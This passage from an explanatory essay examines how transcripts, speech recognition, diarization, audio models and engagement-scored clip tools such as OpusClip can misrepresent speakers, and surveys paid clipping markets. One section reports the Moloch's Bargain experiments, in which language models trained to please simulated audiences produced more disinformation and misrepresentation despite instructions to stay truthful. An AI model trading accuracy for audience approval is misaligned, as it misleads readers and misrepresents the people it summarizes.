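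Another result could support the opposite conclusion. GPT-4o rated how well each summary agreed with the transcript, and it gave lower scores to those written from audio. The researchers conclude that the writers had included information from the sound that the transcript lacks. That is possible, but the scores would also be lower if the writers had misheard or misremembered the calls. An earlier comparison by Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited in *Summarizing Speech*, found that summaries written from speech were more factually consistent than those written from transcripts. Someone would have to compare the summaries with the recordings to find out which explanation is right.

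The loss of tone in a transcript can also distort scores when researchers compare machine summaries with human-written references. Suppose the mayor was being sarcastic about the contractor, and a person working from the transcript writes the reference "The mayor praised the contractor." A machine summary that makes the same mistake will score higher than one that correctly reports the complaint. Writing the reference from the audio would fix this only if the writer noted the sarcasm. Even then, a judge given only the transcript could mark the correct summary as unsupported.

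A reference for speech should therefore note which remarks depend on delivery and how listeners understood them. Writers who listen to the recording may still leave these notes out.

### What evaluators could hear

People evaluating speech summaries have rarely been given the recording. *Summarizing Speech* tabulates 33 human evaluations by what the evaluators received and which qualities they rated. The table below counts these evaluations, treating factuality, factual accuracy and consistency as faithfulness.

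| What evaluators received | Evaluations | Of these, how many rated faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, with or without a transcript | 2 | 0 |
| Video, with or without a transcript | 2 | 1 |
| Text of the conversation, without a recording | 23 | 7 |
| Only summaries, sometimes with a reference | 4 | 1 |
| Not specified | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 10 |

Only one of the 33 evaluations, a study of city council meetings, is known to have had evaluators rate faithfulness with the recording available. A few vaguer entries, such as "error types detection", may also have covered faithfulness. Informativeness was the quality rated most often, in 12 evaluations. None of the evaluations lists tone, and the one that rated whether summaries captured the speakers' intent had its evaluators work from text.

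The survey also lists 14 ways researchers have used language models as judges. The judge received a transcript in eight of them, only summaries or references in the other six, and audio in none.

The main reason is that listening takes much longer than reading. Kroll and Kraus (2024), in *Optimizing the role of human evaluation in LLM-based spoken document summarization systems*, include correct speaker attribution and matching tone in their evaluation criteria. They point out that evaluators who hear the recording can more easily catch problems with tone and speech recognition that are hard to see in a transcript. But in their own example, 65 employees judged summaries of 35 business meetings on fluency, organization, level of detail and unprofessional language, none of which measures whether the summary credited the right person or kept the speaker's tone.

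### Invented words

A transcript can also contain words that nobody said. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues found unsupported text in about 1% of transcriptions by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), about 38% of these cases included potentially harmful or misleading statements, and unsupported text was more common in recordings with long pauses. The same paper cites a 2025 test in which a later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of audio inputs that contained no speech.

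Newer systems also invent text. In *HALAS* (2026), people checked the output of several modern recognizers on deliberately difficult audio and found invented text in 21.4% to 43.8% of utterances, depending on the model. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral, two language models that accept audio. Both models rarely invented text on the cleaner recordings, but did so in up to 20% of cases on noisier telephone calls from CallHome, which also supplied nine of the 13 calls in *Beyond Transcripts*.

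These rates vary mainly with the difficulty of the audio, so they don't show whether the problem has grown or shrunk since 2024. For a podcast recorded in a studio, Koenecke and colleagues' 1% is probably a better guide than the figures from *HALAS*. Even so, if the software transcribed hour-long episodes in half-minute pieces, and each of the 120 pieces had a 1% chance of containing invented text, 70% of episodes would contain some.

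Many of the phrases that transcription software invents are stock phrases, such as subtitle credits and repeated acknowledgments. A subtitle credit in an interview is easy to spot, but an invented "okay" can look like consent. Suppose Ben asks whether the plant could close in June and the mayor says nothing, perhaps out of reluctance. If the software fills the silence with "okay", an assistant could reasonably report that the mayor agreed, and a judge working from the transcript would find the report faithful. Checking the recording's loudness at each transcribed reply would catch many of these cases.

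### Words credited to the wrong person

Assistants sometimes attribute remarks to the wrong speaker even when the transcript is correct. Diarization software, which labels who is speaking, adds its own errors. Its task is particularly hard during a live meeting because it must label each speaker without hearing what comes next. He, Guan and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) measured these errors on 16 recorded meetings in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback*. Their baseline, which combined Google's speech recognition with a program that compares voices, assigned 22% of speaking time to the wrong person, excluding moments when people talked over each other.

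In one meeting, a person offered to explain some code and a second said "Yeah". A third asked whether the code was nicely annotated, and the first admitted that it contained "a load of rubbish". The software merged all four turns and attributed them to the second person, who had said only "Yeah".

The researchers' system lets people correct such errors as they talk. A language model shows them a short summary of the last ten turns. Someone who notices a mistake can say, for example, "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa." The model finds the passage and changes the label, and the software saves that audio as a new sample of Rosa's voice.

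Splitting merged passages where the voice seemed to change reduced the error to 17.3%, and the full system reduced it to 10.4%. Most of that further reduction came from the new voice samples, which alone reduced the error to 12.6%. Relabelling alone left it at 17.7%, slightly higher than after the splitting. Some corrections fixed only part of a passage. In the conversation about code, one corrected the speaker of the offer to explain but still attributed the remark about rubbish to the person who had said "Yeah".

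The figures depend on corrections that GPT-4o, simulating users, wrote with access to the correct transcript. In a manual check on other meetings, 78.9% of such corrections were accurate. Three of the researchers also tested a simpler prototype in their own conversations. They made 13 spoken corrections, which took up about 8% of the time, and the prototype recognized nine. Real participants might tolerate fewer interruptions.

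The on-screen summary is a good place to look for errors, since it shows what each person will appear to have said. An easier option for a podcast producer is to record each speaker on a separate track. Software that transcribes the tracks separately doesn't have to guess who is speaking, as long as the microphones don't pick up other voices.

### Models that take audio directly

A model that processes the recording itself could use the pauses and tone that a transcript leaves out, but such models have difficulty with long recordings. ChronosAudio, the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, tests locating words in time, summarizing, transcribing and labelling speakers. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the 16 models tested, first on recordings of 30 seconds to five minutes and then on recordings of 10 to 20 minutes.

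| Model | Summary | Transcription | Multiple speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.2 → 70.3 | 45.8 → 13.9 | 11.3 → 0.5 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 78.7 → 73.3 | 41.9 → 5.6 | 13.9 → 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.7 → 26.3 | 49.3 → 9.4 | 9.5 → 1.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 77.5 → 18.9 | 53.9 → 0.0 | 19.0 → 3.9 |

The summary score combines how many key points a summary covers with how many of its points are correct. The score for multiple speakers combines the accuracy of the words with the accuracy of the speaker labels. Gemini 3.0 Pro summarized the longer recordings fairly well but almost completely failed to transcribe them with the correct speaker labels. A good summary score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has kept track of who said what.

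The exact scores may be somewhat unreliable. A transcription score of about 50 is surprisingly low for short, clean, synthetic speech, and the instructions or the scoring may partly explain it. Some of the Wikipedia text used for the speech may also have been in the models' training data. Newer models should score higher.

Later benchmarks are closer to real use. *VoiceGiraffe* (2026) uses intact real recordings in English and Chinese, each about an hour long, whereas some earlier tests joined short clips together. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) analyses how models' comprehension changes with audio length and the kind of thinking a question requires.

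None of ChronosAudio's six tasks tests tone or stance, and its synthetic readings of encyclopedia text would offer little of either to test. Experiments that examine tone use single utterances, usually a few seconds long. In *CLASH*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered lines from English-language television so that a model got mainly the words or mainly the delivery. Qwen3-Omni detected sarcasm in the original recordings with an AUC of 0.775, where guessing scores 0.5. Flattening the pitch and loudness lowered the AUC to 0.669. When the words were unintelligible but the pitch remained, it fell to 0.370, worse than guessing, partly because the sarcastic lines were longer and the model gave long unintelligible clips lower sarcasm scores. The model used delivery somewhat but relied mostly on words, which would not help it with a line like "They've been wonderful," where the words alone don't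 show whether the speaker is being sarcastic.

Chen and colleagues found that adding audio to a transcript helped Qwen3-Omni detect more of the sarcasm in sitcom lines, but also made it label more sincere lines sarcastic. The extra false alarms amounted to 9.8% of all the English lines, while missed sarcasm fell by 7.5%. The lines wrongly labeled sarcastic tended to have higher pitch and more pauses, although the sarcastic English lines had lower pitch than the sincere ones.

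To test whether those features caused the errors, the researchers took sincere lines that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses. Two Qwen models then labeled 34% to 61% of the English lines sarcastic. Gemini 3 Flash Preview made the same mistake on 5% to 17% of the altered lines across English and Mandarin. If a mayor sounded nervous or excited while sincerely praising the contractor, a model might label the praise sarcastic, and a summary would then report a complaint that the mayor never made.

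A test for long recordings could start with real interviews and select remarks whose meaning depends on delivery. Listeners who had heard the whole interview would say what the speaker meant, and the researchers would check whether a model's summary agreed. They would need more than a couple of listeners, because at the level of agreement Li and colleagues measured, the average rating from ten people would have a reliability of about 0.64, and from 25 people about 0.82, where 1 is perfect. People who know the context should agree more, so a smaller panel might be enough.

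## Clips chosen for engagement: OpusClip and payment per view

Commercial software already uses pitch, pauses and laughter to select clips, but as signs that people will watch a clip rather than as clues to what the speaker meant. OpusClip, the service mentioned earlier that advertises "viral clips", gives each clip it cuts from a long video a Virality Score from 0 to 99. On its help page, OpusClip presents the score as an estimate of how likely the clip is to go viral, based on four things:

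- **Hook:** whether the opening grabs attention and relates to the video's main topic
- **Flow:** whether the clip moves logically from one part to the next and ends satisfyingly
- **Value:** whether it offers the audience something and connects with them emotionally
- **Trend:** whether it fits current trends and interests

By default, the results page lists clips from highest to lowest score, so the first clip an editor sees is the one predicted to perform best.

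OpusClip (2026) gives more detail in *How to Detect Viral Moments Programmatically with the OpusClip API*, a guide for developers who want to use the scores in their own software. The company trained its model on hundreds of thousands of clips paired with records of how they performed on TikTok, Instagram Reels or YouTube Shorts. The guide lists only hook, flow and trend as parts of the score, so it is unclear whether the score still includes value.

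According to the company, talking-head clips that score 70 or more beat the median clip about 75% of the time. A random clip would beat it half the time, so the score is useful to a marketer if the 75% figure is right. The guide gives no data to support that figure.

A model trained this way learns which features tend to accompany popularity, so it can favour misleading clips without anyone intending it to. It will score clips that drop a qualification higher if similar clips drew more views in the training data, and lower if viewers scrolled past them. OpusClip mentions other checks, such as whether a clip matches the user's request, but neither document describes a component that compares the clip with the speaker's full position.

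### A complete clip can still mislead

OpusClip has a partial answer to this criticism. Flow rewards completeness, so a clip that opens with "That's why" or stops in the middle of an argument should lose points. The guide also calls a high-scoring moment "worthless" if it needs 30 seconds of setup that viewers didn't see, and it advises developers to look for software that takes the surrounding material into account. Avoiding many of the faults that Zhang and colleagues found in extracted summaries therefore serves commercial interests as well as faithfulness, because a viewer who can't tell what "it" refers to will probably scroll on.

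But a clip can make sense on its own and still misrepresent the speaker's view. Suppose the interviewer asks the mayor for the best case for closing the plant. For forty seconds, the mayor argues that the plant is old, its smoke drifts over the school, and the town should close it tomorrow. Then the mayor says, "I used to find that convincing," and describes the problem with the power supply. A clip of only those forty seconds would make the mayor seem to favor closing the plant.

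Those forty seconds have a strong opening, a logical argument and a firm conclusion. Viewers can follow them without any setup, but will get the mayor's position backwards. The flow score may even be higher for the misleading version, because the next sentence would weaken the ending.

Something similar happened to the comedian Conan O'Brien. LateNighter's *What's Missing From the Conan O'Brien Clip Making the Rounds* describes how a reporter for The Daily Caller posted one minute of a conversation at the Oxford Union, a debating society. In the clip, O'Brien argued that comedians who keep swearing at Donald Trump have traded being funny for anger. Commentators treated this as an attack on the late-night hosts Jimmy Kimmel and Stephen Colbert, but O'Brien praised both elsewhere in the conversation.

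The clip accurately conveys one of O'Brien's opinions, but people were wrong about whom he had in mind. The caption's claim that he "ROASTS" comedians probably encouraged this mistake. To catch it, software would have to find the praise for Kimmel and Colbert elsewhere in the recording and recognize that it limits how the clip can fairly be interpreted.

OpusClip's guide leaves the final choice of clips to a person. It describes podcast teams whose software proposes 20 clips per episode, of which an editor publishes five to eight, and it puts the time for human review at 5 to 15 minutes. If each clip lasts a minute, watching all 20 takes 20 minutes, so an editor who keeps to that schedule can't watch every clip in full, let alone the episode.

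A host or producer who was there for the recording could still notice a distortion that a freelancer who sees only the clips would miss. The software can also learn from the clips an editor approves or rejects, but this would reduce misleading clips only if the editor recognizes them.

### How selection can multiply misleading clips

A small difference in scores can have a large effect when an editor publishes only the top-scoring clips. In an invented example, software cuts 80 clips from a podcast, and 20 of them misrepresent the speaker. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and the misleading clips average 1 point higher than the others. These points are not on OpusClip's 0–99 scale.

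The editor publishes the top ten, or one eighth. The cut-off that leaves one eighth of the clips above it is about 1.51 points above the average for faithful clips, and 6.5% of faithful clips exceed it. It is only 0.51 points above the average for misleading clips, so 30.4% of those exceed it. The misleading share of the published clips is therefore

$$\frac{0.25\times 0.304}{0.25\times 0.304+0.75\times 0.065}\approx 0.61$$

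About six of the ten published clips would be misleading, compared with only a quarter of the candidates. This result depends heavily on the assumed gap.

| Average score of misleading clips, compared with faithful ones | Misleading share of the top eighth |
|---|---|
| 1 point higher | 61% |
| Half a point higher | 42% |
| The same | 25% |
| Half a point lower | 12% |
| 1 point lower | 5% |

Stricter selection strengthens the effect. With the 1-point gap, 39% of clips in the top half would mislead, compared with 82% of those in the top 1 in 80, so the most widely promoted clip could be a misleading one.

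Whether the gap exists, and in which direction, has to be measured. Dropping a condition makes a line shorter and bolder, which should help the hook, but a careless cut can also confuse viewers, which should hurt the flow. The gap could easily differ between types of distortion, with merely incomplete clips scoring low and clips like the mayor's forty seconds scoring high.

OpusClip's developer service would make part of this easy to test, because it scores any passage that a user marks with a start and end time. A researcher could submit one version of each passage that stops before the qualification and another that includes it. The second version would be longer, so the test would also need versions extended by a sentence that doesn't qualify the claim, to separate the effect of the qualification from that of length.

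### Selectors trained on journalists' choices

Software can also learn to select quotations from journalists' choices instead of view counts. *Context-Based Quotation Recommendation* (MacLaughlin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used 131,507 quotes that news articles had taken from White House speeches and press conferences. Its program takes an article's title and the text written so far, ranks the paragraphs of a speech by how well they suit the next sentence, and suggests the exact words to quote.

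On speeches it had not seen in training, 40.5% of the program's first choices were the paragraph the journalist had quoted, compared with 28.4% for a standard keyword search. It suggested the exact quote only 12% of the time. Two experienced journalists also found the task hard. For each of 15 quotes from one speech, they marked every paragraph they thought suitable. One journalist's selections included the correct paragraph for ten of the quotes, and the other's did for seven. Even when they knew the right paragraph, one journalist picked the exact quote three times and the other never did.

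Because a speech can contain more than one good quote, the researchers also checked the program's apparent mistakes. Crowd workers reviewed 1,000 cases in which the program had chosen a different paragraph from the journalist's, and judged 85% of the program's choices suitable to quote.

The workers saw the article so far and the paragraph, but not the rest of the speech, so they could judge whether the paragraph was suitable for the article but not whether it faithfully represented the president's position. The program also looks for material that fits what the writer has already written, so a writer who has misunderstood a speech would tend to get quotes that fit the misunderstanding.

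When choosing the exact words to quote, both the program and the two journalists most often erred by including too much. The typical published quote covered only about a quarter of its paragraph, because writers often paraphrased the rest. A clip has no paraphrase around it, so the extra words that counted as a mistake here would often improve it. A clip generator trained on newspaper quotes might learn to cut as much as newspapers do, without the paraphrase that keeps short quotes fair.

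Journalists also prefer to quote certain kinds of sentences. Tan, Peng and Smith (2018), in *You are no Jack Kennedy*, studied which sentences newspapers quoted from US presidential debates between 1980 and 2016. They paired each sentence among the most quoted 10% in its debate with a less quoted sentence of similar length that the same speaker had said within three turns. Their software identified the more quoted sentence in 66% of pairs, compared with 60% for people and 50% for guessing.

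The highlights contained more negative words, which suggests that a program trained on journalists' choices would also favour conflict. But they also contained more hedges (words that express uncertainty). This suggests that editors don't always prefer the boldest claim, at least when they quote whole sentences in print.

The highlights also had less in common with the speaker's previous turn than other sentences did. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that newspapers favour moments when a speaker changes topic or style. A sentence from such a moment may depend less on what came before and so be safer to quote alone, but it may also be unrepresentative of most of what the speaker said in the debate.

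Unrepresentative excerpts can affect how people see a speaker. Tan and colleagues cite research on the 2004 election in which people who only read coverage of a debate rated John Kerry more negatively than people who had watched it. The coverage had highlighted his remark about Dick Cheney's lesbian daughter, which the live audience had paid little attention to.

### Markets for clips

People who are paid per view face the same pressure, even without a scoring model. "Clippers" cut podcasts, livestreams and television into short videos and post them on their own accounts. Michigan Public's *The clipping economy*, a report from the US broadcaster NPR, describes marketplaces where agencies advertise campaigns and pay by the number of views. Sato's *The clippening* (2026), a feature for The Verge, and Digiday's *The case for and against clipping* give further rates.

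| Material to clip | Payment per 1,000 views | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Videos by the YouTuber MrBeast | $0.50 | Digiday |
| Promotion for Polymarket, a prediction market | $0.50 | Michigan Public |
| Major League Baseball games | $1.00 | Michigan Public |
| Joe Rogan and guests discussing AI | $1.20 | Sato |
| *The Dan Bongino Show*, a podcast | $1.50 | Sato |
| *RuPaul's Drag Race*, a television series | $1.75 | Sato |
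| An AI startup's product | $25.00 | Michigan Public |

The payers include podcasters, studios, technology companies and political candidates, though it isn't always clear who is behind a campaign. The Rogan campaign required clips to mention the AI company Perplexity by name, but a Perplexity spokesperson told Sato that the company didn't know of the service running it.

The agencies' own figures may be misleading. Anthony Fujiwara, co-founder of the agency Clipping, told Sato that 62,000 clippers use its platform and earn an average of $3,000 a month. If they all earned that much, the total would be $186 million a month. Digiday cites an October 2025 Bloomberg report that put Clipping's sales at about $7.7 million over ten months, so the average presumably covers only a small group of active clippers.

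The campaigns described in these reports pay clippers by the view and deduct nothing for misleading people. Suppose a campaign pays $1 per 1,000 views. If "We should close the plant tomorrow" gets 400,000 views and the whole three-sentence passage gets 100,000, the clipper earns $400 for the first and $100 for the second, while the mayor has to deal with the angry residents.

Clippers are paid by the view, but a view often means only that the clip appeared in someone's feed. Sato found that one clip from the Rogan campaign had 272,000 views but just over 700 likes, 14 comments and 10 reposts. Many of those viewers may have taken in nothing, so view counts overstate how many people a misleading clip has misled.

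Clips can also reach far more people than the original. According to figures in the NPR report, the streamer Hasan Piker's average livestream gets about 33,000 views, while the average clip of him gets more than 700,000. For most people who come across a speaker like this, the clips are the only evidence of what the speaker thinks.

Digiday reports that several prominent creators, including the streamer Timothy Betar, known as TimTheTatman, object that people clip them "out of context" to push a narrative about them. In 2025 a US Department of Homeland Security video about deportations included a clip of the comedian Theo Von saying "Heard you got deported dude, bye". Sounding Out!, a blog about sound studies, quotes Von's objection that his thoughts on immigration were "a lot more nuanced than this video allows". The department made the video for its own purposes, but the complaint would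 apply equally to a clip chosen for views.

Popular clips don't always make a speaker look worse. Sato describes a clip that spread widely in April 2026, in which the political commentator Tucker Carlson said he would be "tormented" by his part in getting Trump elected. In the same episode, Carlson said that Barack Obama "hated" white people, but that part did not circulate in the same way. Someone who saw only the popular clip could easily think Carlson's views had changed more than they had.

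Media companies used to guard against bad edits by requiring prior approval. Loeb & Loeb's *What is "Clipping" and How is it Changing Social Media?*, a law firm's note from October 2025, observes that owners who want their material to go viral now let strangers edit it. On an interview podcast, though, the owner is usually the host or the network, and the edits may misrepresent a guest who never agreed to this arrangement.

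Payers could restore some control through their instructions to clippers. Sato quotes the brief for Michael Carbonara, a candidate for Congress in Florida, which said that clips must not show him "saying anything Anti-Trump / Anti-White House". A brief like this can produce a misleading set of clips if the candidate has criticized the White House. But a podcaster could also use a brief to require that clips preserve the speaker's position, and refuse to pay for those that don't.

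Platform rules mostly target copying. In April 2026 the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said that original creators should not have to compete with accounts that "simply re-upload" their work. Meta, which owns Instagram, counts a video as unoriginal if the only changes are things like added borders, captions or a different speed. These rules could penalize a stranger who reposts a faithful clip but not a podcast team that posts a misleading clip of its own show.

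US rules on advertising and elections require people to disclose paid content, but disclosure doesn't make a clip faithful. Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, openly paid for clips of a debate and told clippers to disclose the payment, according to Digiday. A viewer told that such a clip was an advertisement still wouldn't know what else Pratt said in his answer.

### Does optimizing for an audience reduce accuracy?

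The closest experiment used newly written text rather than clips. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

For each of 1,024 items in a task, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different profiles, who each commented on both versions and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the versions that the majority preferred. In the other method, it also learned to predict the comments. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' output on 1,024 new items for false or harmful content. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

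Writing posts about news articles is the task most like writing titles and summaries for recordings. The table's second column gives the share of comparisons in which the simulated audience preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

| Model and training method | Preferred to the untrained model | Posts with disinformation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 55.4% | 1.7% → 4.0% |
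| Qwen, choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, choices only | 52.8% | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from the second row. About 49 of 1,024 posts contained disinformation, compared with 17 before. In one post, a death toll of "at least 78" became 80. Llama's posts, by contrast, became both more popular and more accurate. El and Zou report an average increase of 71.1% across the four rows, but they averaged relative changes, so Qwen's low starting point has a large effect on the result. In absolute terms, disinformation rose by an average of about half a percentage point.

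The other two tasks gave more consistent results. Both models' sales pitches misrepresented the product more often, and their campaign statements contained more populist language and disinformation. The absolute changes were again small. With the fuller training, the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches in 1,024.

The abstract also makes the elections result look simpler than it is by combining figures from two training runs. It pairs a 4.9-point gain in votes from one run with increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism from another, which gained only 2.4 points.

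El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people defined only by facts such as age, education and income. The models gained at least as much popularity on average, and misrepresentation and populism rose again. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly, so the effect evidently depends on the audience.

They also tested one of the trained models on people, who preferred its sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This shows that training on a simulated audience can make text more persuasive to real people, though not that the false claims were what persuaded them.

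El and Zou point out that real users may know enough to reject invented claims, which could reduce the problem. Viewers of clips have less of this protection. A shopper can look up what a watch case is made of, but someone who sees the clip of the mayor while scrolling has no quick way to check what the mayor said ten minutes later.

A clip generator also can't invent a death toll, because it selects recorded passages. It shares only the feedback loop with these experiments, in which the software keeps what an audience preferred and nothing in the target rewards accuracy. The result depends on whether the audience prefers the less accurate versions, and the Llama results show that sometimes it doesn't.

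Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied a real platform, Twitter, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and time spent. Participants rated both sets, mixed together in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

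The tweets chosen for engagement expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, rating it 0.06 standard deviations higher, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than those in the chronological set.

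If a clip generator learns from similar behaviour, it will probably favour the angriest minutes of a political interview. Each clip can be faithful on its own, but ten angry minutes from a mostly calm conversation misrepresent how the speaker argued. A checker that examines one clip at a time would miss this.

Milli and colleagues measured emotion and preference, not accuracy, so their results don't show that engagement ranking favours false or misleading tweets. They also studied one platform at one time, with participants who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. They compared whole tweets by different people, whereas a clip generator compares passages by one speaker, which probably differ less in tone.

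The researchers also re-ranked the collected tweets by what each participant said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and partisan content, mainly by removing tweets from the other political side. A clip service that trained on viewers' stated preferences instead of their clicks might also get calmer clips. But viewers who haven't heard the rest of the recording can't report that a clip misrepresents the speaker, so both clicks and stated preferences are poor substitutes for comparing the clip with the recording.

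### Measuring commercial clips

No published study appears to have measured how often commercial AI clips misrepresent speakers. The rate could be low, especially when a podcast's own staff choose the final clips, or it could be as high as in the worked example.

A first study would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take 32 hour-long interviews, have the software produce ten clips from each, and ask two people who had listened to the whole interview whether each clip preserved the speaker's commitments. At $15 an hour, the listening would cost $960. If each person took two minutes to judge a clip, judging all 320 would add $320.

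The sample should include clips with low scores as well as those the software recommends. A sample of only recommended clips would show how often they mislead, but not whether selecting by score raised or lowered that rate. If a quarter of the 320 clips were misleading, the researchers could estimate the difference in average score between misleading clips and the rest to within about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is enough to distinguish the first row of the selection table from the third.
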